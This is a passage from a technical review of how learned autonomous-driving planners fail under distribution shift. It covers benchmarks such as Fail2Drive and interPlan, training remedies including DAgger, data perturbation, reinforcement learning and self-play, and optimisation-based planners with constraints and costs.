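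Pairing also reduces the influence of chance, because a difficult junction lowers both scores in its pair. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 40 points. The difference between the means of two unrelated sets of 100 routes then has a standard error of 5.7 points. With 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores in a pair, the standard error is 3.6 points.

### What the networks lost

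Averaged over the seven learned models, the success rate fell by 22.8%. The combined score, which is the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, fell by 16.3%. For a closer analysis, Gerstenecker and colleagues kept the four models with combined scores above 70 on the familiar routes. These were SimLingo, TransFuser++, HiP-AD, which plans from six cameras, and PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator. The size of the fall depended heavily on what the shifted route required:

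| Category | Example of the shift | Average fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: nothing new to do | Roadworks in another lane | 4.4% |
| Visual, longitudinal: slow down or stop | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Visual, lateral: steer around something | An unfamiliar object blocks the lane | 33.6% |
| Behaviour: act in a new way | Both lanes are blocked | 53.6% |

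The networks coped fairly well when a familiar response, such as braking for something ahead, was still correct. They did badly when they had to wait at an obstacle or follow people on foot. On routes where pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. The text it generates alongside its plan often mentioned a car or cyclist that didn't exist. On the routes closed by a wall, the scores of all four models fell from around 100 to 0.

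Better perception would not have prevented all of this degradation. PlanT 2.0 had the exact positions of the trucks and hay bales on the fully blocked roads, yet its combined score there fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++, the network in the blocked-road example, had the smallest fall of the four networks, at 26.7%.

Some of the pairs in effect test for causal confusion. CARLA's standard construction site has a large warning sign and a row of traffic cones, and Gerstenecker and colleagues removed one or the other. Without the sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0, although the sign still stood in its lane and its input included the sign's position. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would. Both networks had apparently learned to change lanes in response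 to particular objects found at roadworks rather than to a blocked lane.

However, a network can score lower even when it recognises what is in front of it. When snow or stickers covered parts of stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It had recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

### What a pair does not hold fixed

For three of the new classes (the wall, the fully blocked road and the pedestrians in the lane), the familiar route contains no scenario, so the model only has to follow an open road. The shifted route is therefore harder as well as unfamiliar, and the 53.6% fall reflects both differences. A better control for the blocked road would be a familiar obstacle at which the networks had learned to stop and wait, but their training drives contained none.

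Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based driver, whose success rate fell by only 1.8%, from 97.0% to 95.3%. This confirms that nearly all the shifted routes are drivable, but it is weak evidence on whether rules generalise better than networks, because this driver reads the simulator's true state and the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested the same driver on their own scenario, where a vending machine stuck out 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane. The driver hit the machine in all 36 runs, although at least 2.32 metres remained free for a car 1.84 metres wide. Using this driver to decide which routes are possible would therefore have wrongly ruled out the whole series.

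Relative falls are also misleading for weak models, which already fail most familiar routes, so their scores have little room to fall. The driving score of TCP, the network with a single front camera, fell by just 0.8%, but it started at only 24.7. UniAD's combined score for steering around obstacles rose by 84%, but only to 13.0.

### Later models

*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects Fail2Drive results for several newer networks. The table shows three of these networks alongside the four strongest models from the original test and the rule-based driver.

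| Model | Input | Success rate (%), familiar → shifted | Combined score, familiar → shifted | Fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7 → 56.7 | 72.4 → 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3 → 55.0 | 80.9 → 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | camera, LiDAR | 78.5 → 61.1 | 80.8 → 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0 → 58.0 | 86.4 → 64.8 | 25.0% |
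| BevAD | six cameras | 83.3 → 68.7 | 85.3 → 74.9 | 12.2% |
| TFv6 | camera, LiDAR, radar | 93.3 → 70.7 | 91.7 → 74.8 | 18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | cameras, LiDAR, radar | 95.0 → 75.0 | 93.3 → 78.3 | 16.0% |
| Rule-based driver | true simulator state | 97.0 → 95.3 | 96.3 → 94.6 | 1.7% |

The newer networks drive better on both kinds of route, but they still do worse on the shifted routes than on the familiar ones. Whether this gap has narrowed depends on whether it is measured by successes or failures. BridgeDrive's success rate falls by 21% and SimLingo's by 31%, so BridgeDrive seems less sensitive to the shift. But BridgeDrive's failure rate rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while SimLingo's roughly doubles, from 20.7% to 45%, which makes BridgeDrive seem more sensitive. The failure rates are more informative for someone deciding how far to trust a network that rarely fails in familiar traffic.

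Ling and colleagues' own method generates text only when that is likely to help. It raised SimLingo's success rate on shifted routes from 55% to 59%, but with 100 routes, a gain this small could be due to chance. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) reached 66% by training SimLingo further on situations that its own errors had caused.

A benchmark tests driving in unfamiliar situations only if developers haven't used its scenarios to improve their system. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a runtime system to SimLingo. A version they froze before working on Fail2Drive raised SimLingo's success rate, averaged over familiar and shifted routes, from 67% to 80%. After they revised the system using Fail2Drive routes, the success rate was 92%. Some of the extra 12 percentage points may be general improvement, but the second test was no longer on unseen scenarios.

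### Varying one factor in steps

Comparing two conditions doesn't show at what point between them a network begins to fail, so Bulat and colleagues change one measured quantity in small steps. In one series, they narrow the gap between two parked cars over 12 steps from 3.64 metres to zero, and classify gaps below 2.30 metres as blocked. For each width, they estimate how often a model attempts the gap and how often it gets through without contact.

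TFv6 attempted the gap in at least half of runs at widths down to about 2.82 metres and passed cleanly in at least half at widths down to about 2.84 metres, so it sensibly stopped attempting the gap at roughly the width where it would have begun to fail. BridgeDrive attempted every width, even when the gap was completely closed, and once pushed a parked car 55 metres along the road. The Fail2Drive averages, on which BridgeDrive is ahead of TFv6, do not show this difference.

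The experiment also revealed a fault in CARLA's driving score, one of the two components of Fail2Drive's combined score. It multiplies the completed share of the route by a penalty for collisions and other violations. A model that pushes past a blockage pays the penalty but gets credit for the rest of the route. On the blocked widths, SimLingo never stopped and hit the cars in all 12 runs, yet averaged 52.2, while the models that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Pushing through doesn't always pay, since BridgeDrive averaged only 36.1. Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, decision accuracy:

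$$\mathrm{DA}=\tfrac12\big(\Pr[\text{clean pass}\mid\text{passable}]+\Pr[\text{stop}\mid\text{blocked}]\big).$$

A model that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that never stops but gets through every passable gap cleanly. The rule-based driver averaged 0.74, TFv6 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26 over the parked-car tests and two series of left turns across oncoming traffic. Even TFv6, which was cautious at parked cars, waited in only 6 of the 29 cases where the gap in traffic was too short.

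In another series, Bulat and colleagues varied only the object, placing fourteen different ones half a metre into the lane and leaving about 8 metres of road free. Every model drove past twelve of them cleanly each time, including a dog house and a trampoline. Only a vending machine and a plastic chair caused any trouble. An unfamiliar appearance is evidently not enough to cause failure when there is plenty of room, whereas Fail2Drive's new obstacles require a proper avoidance manoeuvre.

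Each condition needs repeated runs because results can vary even when the scenario and seed stay the same. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulator's physics diverged. With one run per condition, a researcher could easily mistake this difference for the effect of a distribution shift.

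### What interPlan adds

interPlan puts planners in altered versions of real traffic scenes. The falls are much larger than on Fail2Drive. The Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scores 82.4 on the ordinary Val14 scenarios with reactive traffic and 24.7 on interPlan. Le Large and colleagues give these scores for it and for other planners:

| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive | interPlan | Relative fall |
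|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82.4 | 24.7 | 70% |
| FlowDrive | learned | 85.4 | 37.0 | 57% |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54.2 | 25.0 | 54% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | fixed formula | 77.3 | 31.2 | 60% |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92.1 | 41.2 | 55% |
| Replay of the human drive | recording | 80.3 | 14.8 | 82% |

The Diffusion Planner's fall can't all be attributed to distribution shift. The Intelligent Driver Model has no training data, yet it loses 60%, more than FlowDrive does. It has no rule for driving around an obstacle, which interPlan often requires. Unlike Fail2Drive, interPlan has no matched set of unaltered scenes, and its tasks are different and harder. Its scores are good evidence that a planner can't handle certain situations, but they don't show whether the cause is unfamiliarity or lack of ability.

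The number of scenarios also limits what one can conclude. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean score of 80 independent scenarios has a standard error of at most 5.6 points. Chance therefore can't explain a fall of 58 points, but it could explain the 4-point difference between FlowDrive and PDM-Closed. The Diffusion Planner and PDM-Open score almost the same on interPlan, although PDM-Open receives no information about other vehicles. Whatever the Diffusion Planner has learned about traffic gives it no advantage over PDM-Open in these scenarios, though it leads by 28 points in ordinary scenes.

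### Why open-loop error misleads

The last row of the table, a replay of the human drive, is an extreme case of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop quality. Its open-loop error is zero because it matches the recording, but in closed loop it scores 15 on interPlan, lower than every planner in the table. The human never met the obstacles that interPlan adds, and a planner that steered around them would have a larger open-loop error than one that drove into them.

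Distance from the recorded human drive is a poor measure of danger, even in unaltered scenes, where the recording shows one good way to drive. Suppose a planner drives 1 metre per second slower than the human for five seconds. It falls 5 metres behind, and its average error is 2.5 metres, though the plan may be safe. Another plan that stays 0.3 metres to the right of the human's path and scrapes a parked car has an average error about an eighth as large.

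Like PDM-Open, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, also by Dauner and colleagues, has open-loop and closed-loop results that diverge. PDM-Closed led the closed-loop comparison when it appeared, but Le Large and colleagues describe its open-loop performance as very poor. A developer choosing between the two by open-loop error would have picked PDM-Open, which performs worse in closed-loop driving.

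Open-loop tests also rarely include the situations in which mistakes are most dangerous. Zhong and colleagues compared SimLingo's training drives with its closed-loop driving by time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if they carried on as they were. SimLingo came close to a collision far more often than the expert had in the training data. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes. An open-loop test on the expert's drives would contain few near-collisions, so a large error in them would barely change the average.

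*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) criticized end-to-end driving research for relying mostly on distance errors and collision rates computed on recordings. Fail2Drive takes its short, single-scenario format from this closed-loop benchmark.

### Real data from other places and rare situations

For a shift between real cities, the natural control is a second network trained in the new city. UrbanDriver's fall from 0.57 in its training city, Las Vegas, to 0.18 in Singapore may partly reflect streets that are harder for any planner. If $S_{A\to B}$ is the score in city $B$ of a network trained in city $A$, the cost of unfamiliarity is

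$$S_{B\to B}-S_{A\to B},$$

provided that both networks have the same design and the same amount of training data. If a network trained in Singapore scored 0.45 there, unfamiliarity would account for 0.27 of UrbanDriver's fall of 0.39, and the difficulty of the city for the remaining 0.12. Even then, left-hand traffic, road layout and local driving habits would all have changed together, so the comparison would measure the effect of the city as a whole.

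Other tests on real data collect rare situations instead of comparing places. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports results on Waymo-E2E, a set of challenging and unusual recorded scenes, using the average distance from the recorded path and a score based on human ratings. Raters can approve of a plan that differs from what the driver did, which addresses one weakness of open-loop error, but the test is still open-loop. The network was also trained on scenes from Waymo-E2E, so the test situations are rare but not necessarily unfamiliar. One of the network's two variants gained more on Waymo-E2E and the other gained more on the first version of NAVSIM, so the choice of dataset can change which design looks better, even among tests on real recordings.

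## Reducing the shift during training

A network trained on recordings is bad at correcting its own errors because the expert rarely had such errors to correct. Engineers can supply the missing examples during training. If they have only the recordings, they can alter the recorded drives. If an expert is available, they can ask what to do in the situations that the network's errors lead to. If they have a simulator, they can let the network practise in it and learn from the consequences.

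### Altering the recorded drives

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a planner at Waymo, a self-driving car company, on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous human driving. With behaviour cloning alone, the network would still get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, although there was room to pass.

They therefore created artificial examples of recovery. They took a recorded stretch of driving, kept its start and end, and at the midpoint moved the car by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60°. They then fitted a smooth curve through the start, the shifted midpoint and the end, and discarded curves that were too sharp to drive. In each new example, the car starts at the shifted midpoint, and the correct answer is the rest of the curve, which leads back to the original path. This is easy when the network's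 input is a top-down drawing, because a program can redraw the scene from the new position. Producing matching camera images would be much harder.

Some altered drives hit another vehicle or leave the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these and added penalties to the loss. The penalty for collisions is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y),$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the drawing in pixels. $B_k$ is the predicted probability that the ego vehicle covers a pixel at future step $k$, and $O_k$ is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. On unaltered recordings this term soon becomes negligible, because the human never collided and the network learns to plan close to the human's path. The altered drives keep it active. But the imitation loss still pulls the network towards copying those collisions, so the final version ignored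 the imitation loss in a random half of the examples.

Each version of the network then drove 20 simulated approaches to a bend, starting off-centre and at the wrong angle. The version trained without altered drives never recovered. The version trained with them recovered in the 10 runs with lower starting speeds, and versions that also gave imitation less weight than the penalties recovered in all 20. In tests with a parked car, the final version collided 10% of the time and the others about half the time.

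Bansal and colleagues also hid the car's past positions in half of the examples, to counter the copycat problem. Otherwise the network might learn to stop at a stop sign only when its past positions showed that the car was already slowing down. In 20 scenarios simulated with and without the stop sign, the final network behaved correctly every time.

Training on altered drives can have side effects. The network might learn to copy the odd driving in them, so Bansal and colleagues gave them a tenth of the weight of real drives. The final version was also too aggressive behind slow cars. In two of 20 tests, it tried to pass the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. A version trained with half the weight on imitation in every example did better in these tests, so the aggression may come from ignoring imitation completely in some examples.

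The method reduces policy-induced shift, but only near the recorded paths. It adds no new cities or kinds of obstacle, so it does little to reduce external shift. The recovery is a geometric curve, which doesn't show how a driver would return to the lane with a cyclist alongside.

### Disturbing the expert during recording

If engineers can still choose how to record the drives, they can capture real recoveries by adding noise to the expert's actions. When the noise pushes the car off course, the recording shows how the expert brings it back. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues explain why this method can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

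Simchowitz and colleagues' two systems illustrate the idea. A learner could not use ordinary recordings to tell them apart because the offset $y$ was always 0. Suppose noise adds 0.1 to one action, which makes $y=0.1$ at the next step. The expert in System 1 then changes its action by $-0.15$ and the expert in System 2 by $+0.0875$, so the recordings now contain the correction each system needs.

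The noise doesn't have to push the vehicle in every possible direction. A network's errors reach the vehicle through its actions, just as the noise does, so the noise produces the largest deviations in the directions where the network's errors would also have the largest effect. Let $E_{\text{drive}}$ be the squared deviation from the expert, added up over a drive of $T$ steps and capped at each step, and let $E_{\text{data}}$ be the squared error on the recordings. If half of the recordings contain noise of size $\sigma$, then, up to constants that don't depend on $T$,

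$$E_{\text{drive}}\lesssim\frac{T}{\sigma^{2}}\,E_{\text{data}}.$$

The proof requires that the expert can stabilise the system, that the vehicle's response and both policies are smooth, and that $\sigma$ is not too large.

The recording must store the action the expert intended, without the added noise, or the network will learn the noise too. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training on the intended actions improved performance at a noise level where training on the noisy actions ruined it. Some drives should also be recorded without noise, so that the network gets enough examples of the undisturbed path.

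With both precautions, a single round of recording did about as well on HalfCheetah as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. Zhang and colleagues didn't test driving, where the method has the drawback that someone has to disturb a moving car. A simulator or a closed track allows much more noise than a public road does. Like altered recordings, noise reduces policy-induced shift around the expert's drives but adds no unfamiliar objects or places to the training data.

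### Executing actions in chunks

Action chunking leaves the recordings unchanged but lets the network react to its own errors less often. Suppose the vehicle by itself reduces any deviation by 20% per step, but the network's reaction triples the deviation each time it runs. If the network runs at every step, the deviation changes by a factor of $3\times0.8=2.4$ per step and grows quickly. If the network runs only once every eight steps, the deviation changes by a factor of $3\times0.8^8\approx0.5$ per chunk and shrinks. In this simplified example, a chunk of five steps is just long enough to shrink the deviation. In general, the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the network amplifies the deviation.

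This works only if the vehicle executes the whole chunk. In a difficult simulated robot-arm task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate much more than merely predicting further ahead did. A low-level controller kept the arm at each commanded position, which made the system stable between runs of the network. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller and is unstable, chunking made performance much worse.

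For a car, this suggests sending the controller a path fixed to the map rather than a series of steering angles, because nothing corrects a wrong heading while the car carries out the steering angles. Even with such a path, chunking only limits how far the network's own errors grow, and doesn't help when the network's plan for an unfamiliar obstacle is wrong from the start.

### Asking the expert about the network's mistakes

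Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, collects the situations that the network actually reaches. The method of Ross and colleagues works as follows:

1. Record the expert's drives and train a first network on them.
2. Let the network drive and record the situations it reaches. In early rounds, the expert can take over at random steps, so that a poor network doesn't spend most of its time in hopeless situations.
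3. Ask the expert what it would do in each recorded situation.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new network on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the network that does best in validation.

After enough rounds, at least one of the networks satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+uT\epsilon_N+O(1).$$

As before, $J$ is the expected cost of a drive, $T$ is its length, and $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to that cost if the expert drives afterwards. $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single network could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds. For the one-minute drive, the quadratic bound allowed 36 steps of extra cost. With the same error rate and an expert who can always limit the damage to 20 steps, the main term of the new bound is $20\times600\times0.0001=1.2$ steps.

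This linear bound rests on several assumptions:

- The expert can recover from the network's mistakes. If the network makes its mistake just before an unavoidable crash, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.
- A single network can copy the expert in all the collected situations. If the expert uses information that the network doesn't receive, $\epsilon_N$ stays high.
- The training method performs nearly as well over the rounds as the best fixed network would have. Ross and colleagues guarantee this for strongly convex losses, a condition that deep networks generally don't meet.
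- There are enough rounds. The proof needs a number roughly proportional to $uT$, even with unlimited driving in each round, which would be about 12,000 in the example. The experiments used 20.

In one of these experiments, a simple controller learned to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart from a human player. With behaviour cloning, extra laps by the player didn't help, because they were all very similar. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck right against an obstacle, a position the program never reached. DAgger collected such positions, and the controller learned to get free.

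PILOT combines DAgger with an optimiser, which is much easier to query than a person. While the network drives, a person has to choose steering angles without feeling the car respond to them, and may answer the same situation differently on another day. An optimiser has neither problem, and at the speed it reached in PILOT's example scenario, it could label 5,000 situations in under 15 minutes.

The disadvantage is that the network also learns any flaw in the optimiser's criteria. An optimiser can also use information that the network lacks. The Mario program had full access to the game's internal state, while the controller received only features of the image, so the controller's input did not always contain the information that determined the program's actions.

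DAgger reduces policy-induced shift more directly than altered recordings do, because the errors in its data come from the network's own driving. SimLingo improved on Fail2Drive's shifted routes after training with RoG-DAgger, which suggests that the benefit can extend to some external shift. But DAgger records what the expert would do only in situations that occur while the network drives. If no street is ever completely blocked during training, DAgger collects no data on how the expert would handle one.

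### Adding a reward for safe driving

In reinforcement learning, a reward takes the place of the expert's answers. The network drives in a simulator, a program scores each step, and training makes actions more likely if they lead to higher scores later in the drive. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with imitation at Waymo:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

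$R$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less, $D$ is the set of recordings, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The reward was 0 while the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge, and became negative as it got closer. Outside the recorded situations, the network has to rely mainly on the reward.

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A separate network estimated how likely each ten-second segment was to lead to a collision or near miss. The table compares methods trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road.

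| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, which trains the network to make its own simulated drives resemble human ones. Across all segments, it was no better. It also made less progress, although adding a small reward for progress largely corrected this without much loss of safety.

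Another side effect comes from the simulator, in which replayed vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined method and found that in 15 of them, the ego vehicle had departed from the human's drive and a replayed vehicle had then run into it, compared with 6 for closed-loop imitation. A real driver might have braked. The network therefore trains on the policy-induced shift in its own position, but not on how traffic would respond.

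### Correcting failed plans

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply corrections and rewards to a driving network that already performs well, built on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They first run the network on the training scenes and collect plans that would cause an at-fault collision or leave the road. For each failed plan, they search a bank of human trajectories for a similar one that is safe in the same scene, to use as the correction. They then train the network on an extra task, in which it receives the scene and the failed plan and has to output what went wrong, as computed by the simulator, followed by the correction. When driving, the network plans directly from the scene without this step.

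Training on these corrections raised the open-loop score on NAVSIM from 87.7 to 88.6. When the human driver's trajectory in the same scene was used as the correction instead, the score was only 88.2, although the human trajectories scored slightly higher on average than the ones from the bank. A small change to the network's own plan may be easier to learn than a completely different manoeuvre.

Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 91.7. The reward is

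$$R=2F+(1-0.5F)\,S+0.25\,F\,P,$$

where $F$ is 1 for a plan that avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the road and keeps enough time to collision, and 0 otherwise. $S$ measures safety margins and $P$ progress, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe plan can score at most 1 and a safe plan at least 2, so no amount of progress can compensate for a collision. When Sun and colleagues used the NAVSIM score itself as the reward, progress rose just as much, from 82.0 to 87.2, but the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.7 to 98.2. With their own reward it stayed at 98.7.

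The corrections made the final network safer but more cautious. Reinforcement learning without them scored 97.8 for avoiding collisions and 88.8 for progress, compared with 87.2 for progress when they were included.

RefineDrive mainly compensates for the lack of a collision term in the imitation loss. Each plan starts from a recorded scene, and the network never has to continue from where its previous plan left the car, so the method doesn't directly train against policy-induced shift. R²LPL, a concurrent method from Sun and colleagues, does build corrections from states reached in closed loop.

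### Self-play

A driving policy can also be trained without human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. One network controls all the road users in a scene, sometimes more than a hundred, and learns from all of them. These road users range from trucks to bicycles and differ in how closely they follow traffic laws. Because they react to one another, the network also encounters traffic that responds to its mistakes, which replayed recordings cannot provide.

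The policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. The nuPlan score is impressive for a network that never trained on human driving, but it is weak evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar situations. PDM-Closed scores almost as high on nuPlan but does poorly on interPlan. *CaRL* (2025), another work on reinforcement learning for driving, uses nuPlan to test everyday driving and CARLA to test safety-critical scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report state-of-the-art results on CARLA, which are better evidence of robustness.

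Self-play also has side effects. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained in a similar way to GIGAFLOW on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They performed worse, ignored stop signs, exploited a weakness in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Copies of the same network may give way to each other where a human driver wouldn't. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this difference by adding a reward for actions that are likely under a model of human driving.

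Training on a wider variety of maps leads to far fewer collisions, up to a point. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play alone had at-fault collisions in 42.8% of tests after training on 10 maps, 28.9% with 100 and 5.8% with 1,000. The rate was 3.2% with 10,000 maps and 3.8% with 50,000, so the benefit had levelled off by 10,000. The traffic in these tests followed the Intelligent Driver Model. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, but adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%.

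Self-play can also directly reduce one kind of external shift, an unfamiliar road layout. *NOMAD*, the method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), trains a policy on the map of a new city before it drives there. This requires no recordings from that city, but a map doesn't show how aggressively local drivers merge or where people cross the road.

None of these training methods limits what a network does in a situation that nobody generated. A simulator can create millions of combinations of vehicles and junctions, but if none includes a wall with a picture of a road on it, the network is not trained to respond to one. Adding the wall fixes that omission, but the network's response to other missing objects remains just as uncertain.

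## Writing safety and comfort as constraints and costs

A safety layer can limit what a network does in a situation that nobody generated for training, but engineers first have to define an acceptable plan in terms that a program can compute. One way is to write planning as an optimisation problem, finding the lowest-cost trajectory that respects certain limits. In PILOT, the expert and the runtime correction solve the same optimisation problem, which Pulver and colleagues took from *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (Eiras, Hawasly and colleagues, 2020).

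### The limits on a plan

A plan has $N=40$ steps of $\Delta t=0.2$ seconds, eight seconds in all. At step $k$, the state $z_k=(x_k,y_k,\phi_k,v_k)$ contains the ego vehicle's distance along the reference path, its sideways offset from that path, its heading relative to the path, and its speed. The optimiser chooses the controls $u_k=(a_k,\delta_k)$, which are the acceleration and the steering angle. The problem is

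$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{z_{1:N},\,u_{0:N-1}}\quad & J\\
\text{subject to}\quad & z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k)\\
& v_{\min}\le v_k\le v_{\max}\\
& a_{\min}\le a_k\le a_{\max},\qquad |a_{k+1}-a_k|\le \dot a_{\max}\Delta t\\
& |\delta_k|\le\delta_{\max},\qquad |\delta_{k+1}-\delta_k|\le\dot\delta_{\max}\Delta t\\
& b_r(x_k^{c})\le y_k^{c}\le b_l(x_k^{c})\\
& (p_k^{c}/A_k)^2+(q_k^{c}/B_k)^2>1.
\end{aligned}
$$

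The function $f$ is a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{k+1}&=x_k+v_k\cos(\phi_k+\delta_k)\,\Delta t, & y_{k+1}&=y_k+v_k\sin(\phi_k+\delta_k)\,\Delta t,\\
\phi_{k+1}&=\phi_k+\tfrac{2v_k}{L}\sin(\delta_k)\,\Delta t, & v_{k+1}&=v_k+a_k\,\Delta t.
\end{aligned}
$$

$L$ is the distance between the axles, which both papers set to 4.8 metres. This constraint prevents the optimiser from sliding the car sideways or stopping it instantly. The other limits have these values:

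| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Acceleration | −3 to 3 m/s² |
| Jerk | up to 0.5 m/s³ in either direction |
| Steering angle | up to 0.45 rad (26°) to either side |
| Change of steering angle | up to 0.18 rad (10°) per second |

The model does not include tyre grip. At 10 m/s, full steering would produce a sideways acceleration of about 18 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can deliver, and no constraint prevents it.

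The last two constraints apply to each of the car's four corners, marked $c$. The corner has to stay between the right border $b_r$ and the left border $b_l$ of the drivable surface, and outside an ellipse around the predicted position of every other road user. $A_k$ and $B_k$ are half the length and half the width of the ellipse, and $p_k^c$ and $q_k^c$ are the corner's distances from its centre in those two directions. With $A=3$ and $B=1.5$ metres, a corner 2 metres ahead of the centre and 1 metre to the side gives $(2/3)^2+(1/1.5)^2\approx 0.89$. This is less than 1, so the corner is inside the ellipse and the plan is not allowed. If the prediction is uncertain, the ellipse grows until it covers the road user with a chosen probability.

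Checking only the corners keeps the calculation simple, but it can miss small objects. The car in the experiments by Eiras and colleagues is 1.9 metres wide. A pedestrian with a half-metre ellipse, standing in front of the middle of the bumper, is 0.95 metres from the nearest corner, so the constraint would allow the car to drive over the pedestrian. The ellipse has to extend well over 0.95 metres to each side to prevent this. The constraints also apply only at the steps, and a car at 10 m/s moves 2 metres between steps.

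### The cost

Many plans usually satisfy all the limits, and the cost determines which of them the vehicle drives. With the weights that Pulver and colleagues report, it is

$$J=\sum_k\Big[2.5\,(v_k-v_g)^2+0.05\,y_k^2+0.1\,(x_k-x_g)^2+1.0\,a_k^2+2.0\,\delta_k^2\Big].$$

The first three terms reward progress. They measure the difference from the target speed $v_g$, the sideways distance from the reference path, and the remaining distance to an end point $x_g$ further along that path. The last two terms encourage comfort by penalising strong acceleration, strong braking and large steering angles.

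The weights can only be interpreted together with the units. Suppose the target speed is 8 m/s and a van has stopped in the lane. Waiting behind it adds $2.5\times8^2=160$ to the cost at each step, while driving past it 2 metres to the side of the path adds $0.05\times2^2=0.2$ for the offset, plus a little for steering. The planner will therefore overtake whenever the constraints allow it. Squaring the acceleration also favours gentler braking over a longer time. To lose 2 m/s, the car can brake at 1 m/s² for ten steps, for a total acceleration cost of 10, or at 2 m/s² for five steps, for a total of 20. Pulver and colleagues chose the weights by a grid search, trying many combinations of values.

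### Hard constraints, costs and slack

Collision could also be a cost, but then the optimiser could trade it against progress. Waiting eight seconds behind the stopped van added 6,400 to the plan's cost through the speed term alone. If a collision added 1,000, driving into the van could have the lower total cost. A penalty of 10,000 might prevent this, but engineers would have to check it again whenever they changed another weight. For this reason, Eiras and colleagues consider planners that rely on a single weighted objective to be brittle. They make collision avoidance a hard constraint, which no accepted plan may break.

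The disadvantage of hard constraints is that sometimes no plan satisfies all of them, which makes the problem infeasible. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that the controller then has no command to send and another controller has to take over. Even when a plan does exist, an optimiser can fail to find it in time, or at all.

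A soft constraint avoids infeasibility by allowing violations at a price. Engineers add a slack variable $s\ge0$ to the limit and a penalty to the cost. For braking at up to 3 m/s²,

$$-a_k\le 3+s_k,\qquad J_{\text{new}}=J+\rho\sum_k s_k.$$

If avoiding a pedestrian requires braking at 5 m/s², the optimiser can set $s_k$ to 2 and still return a plan.

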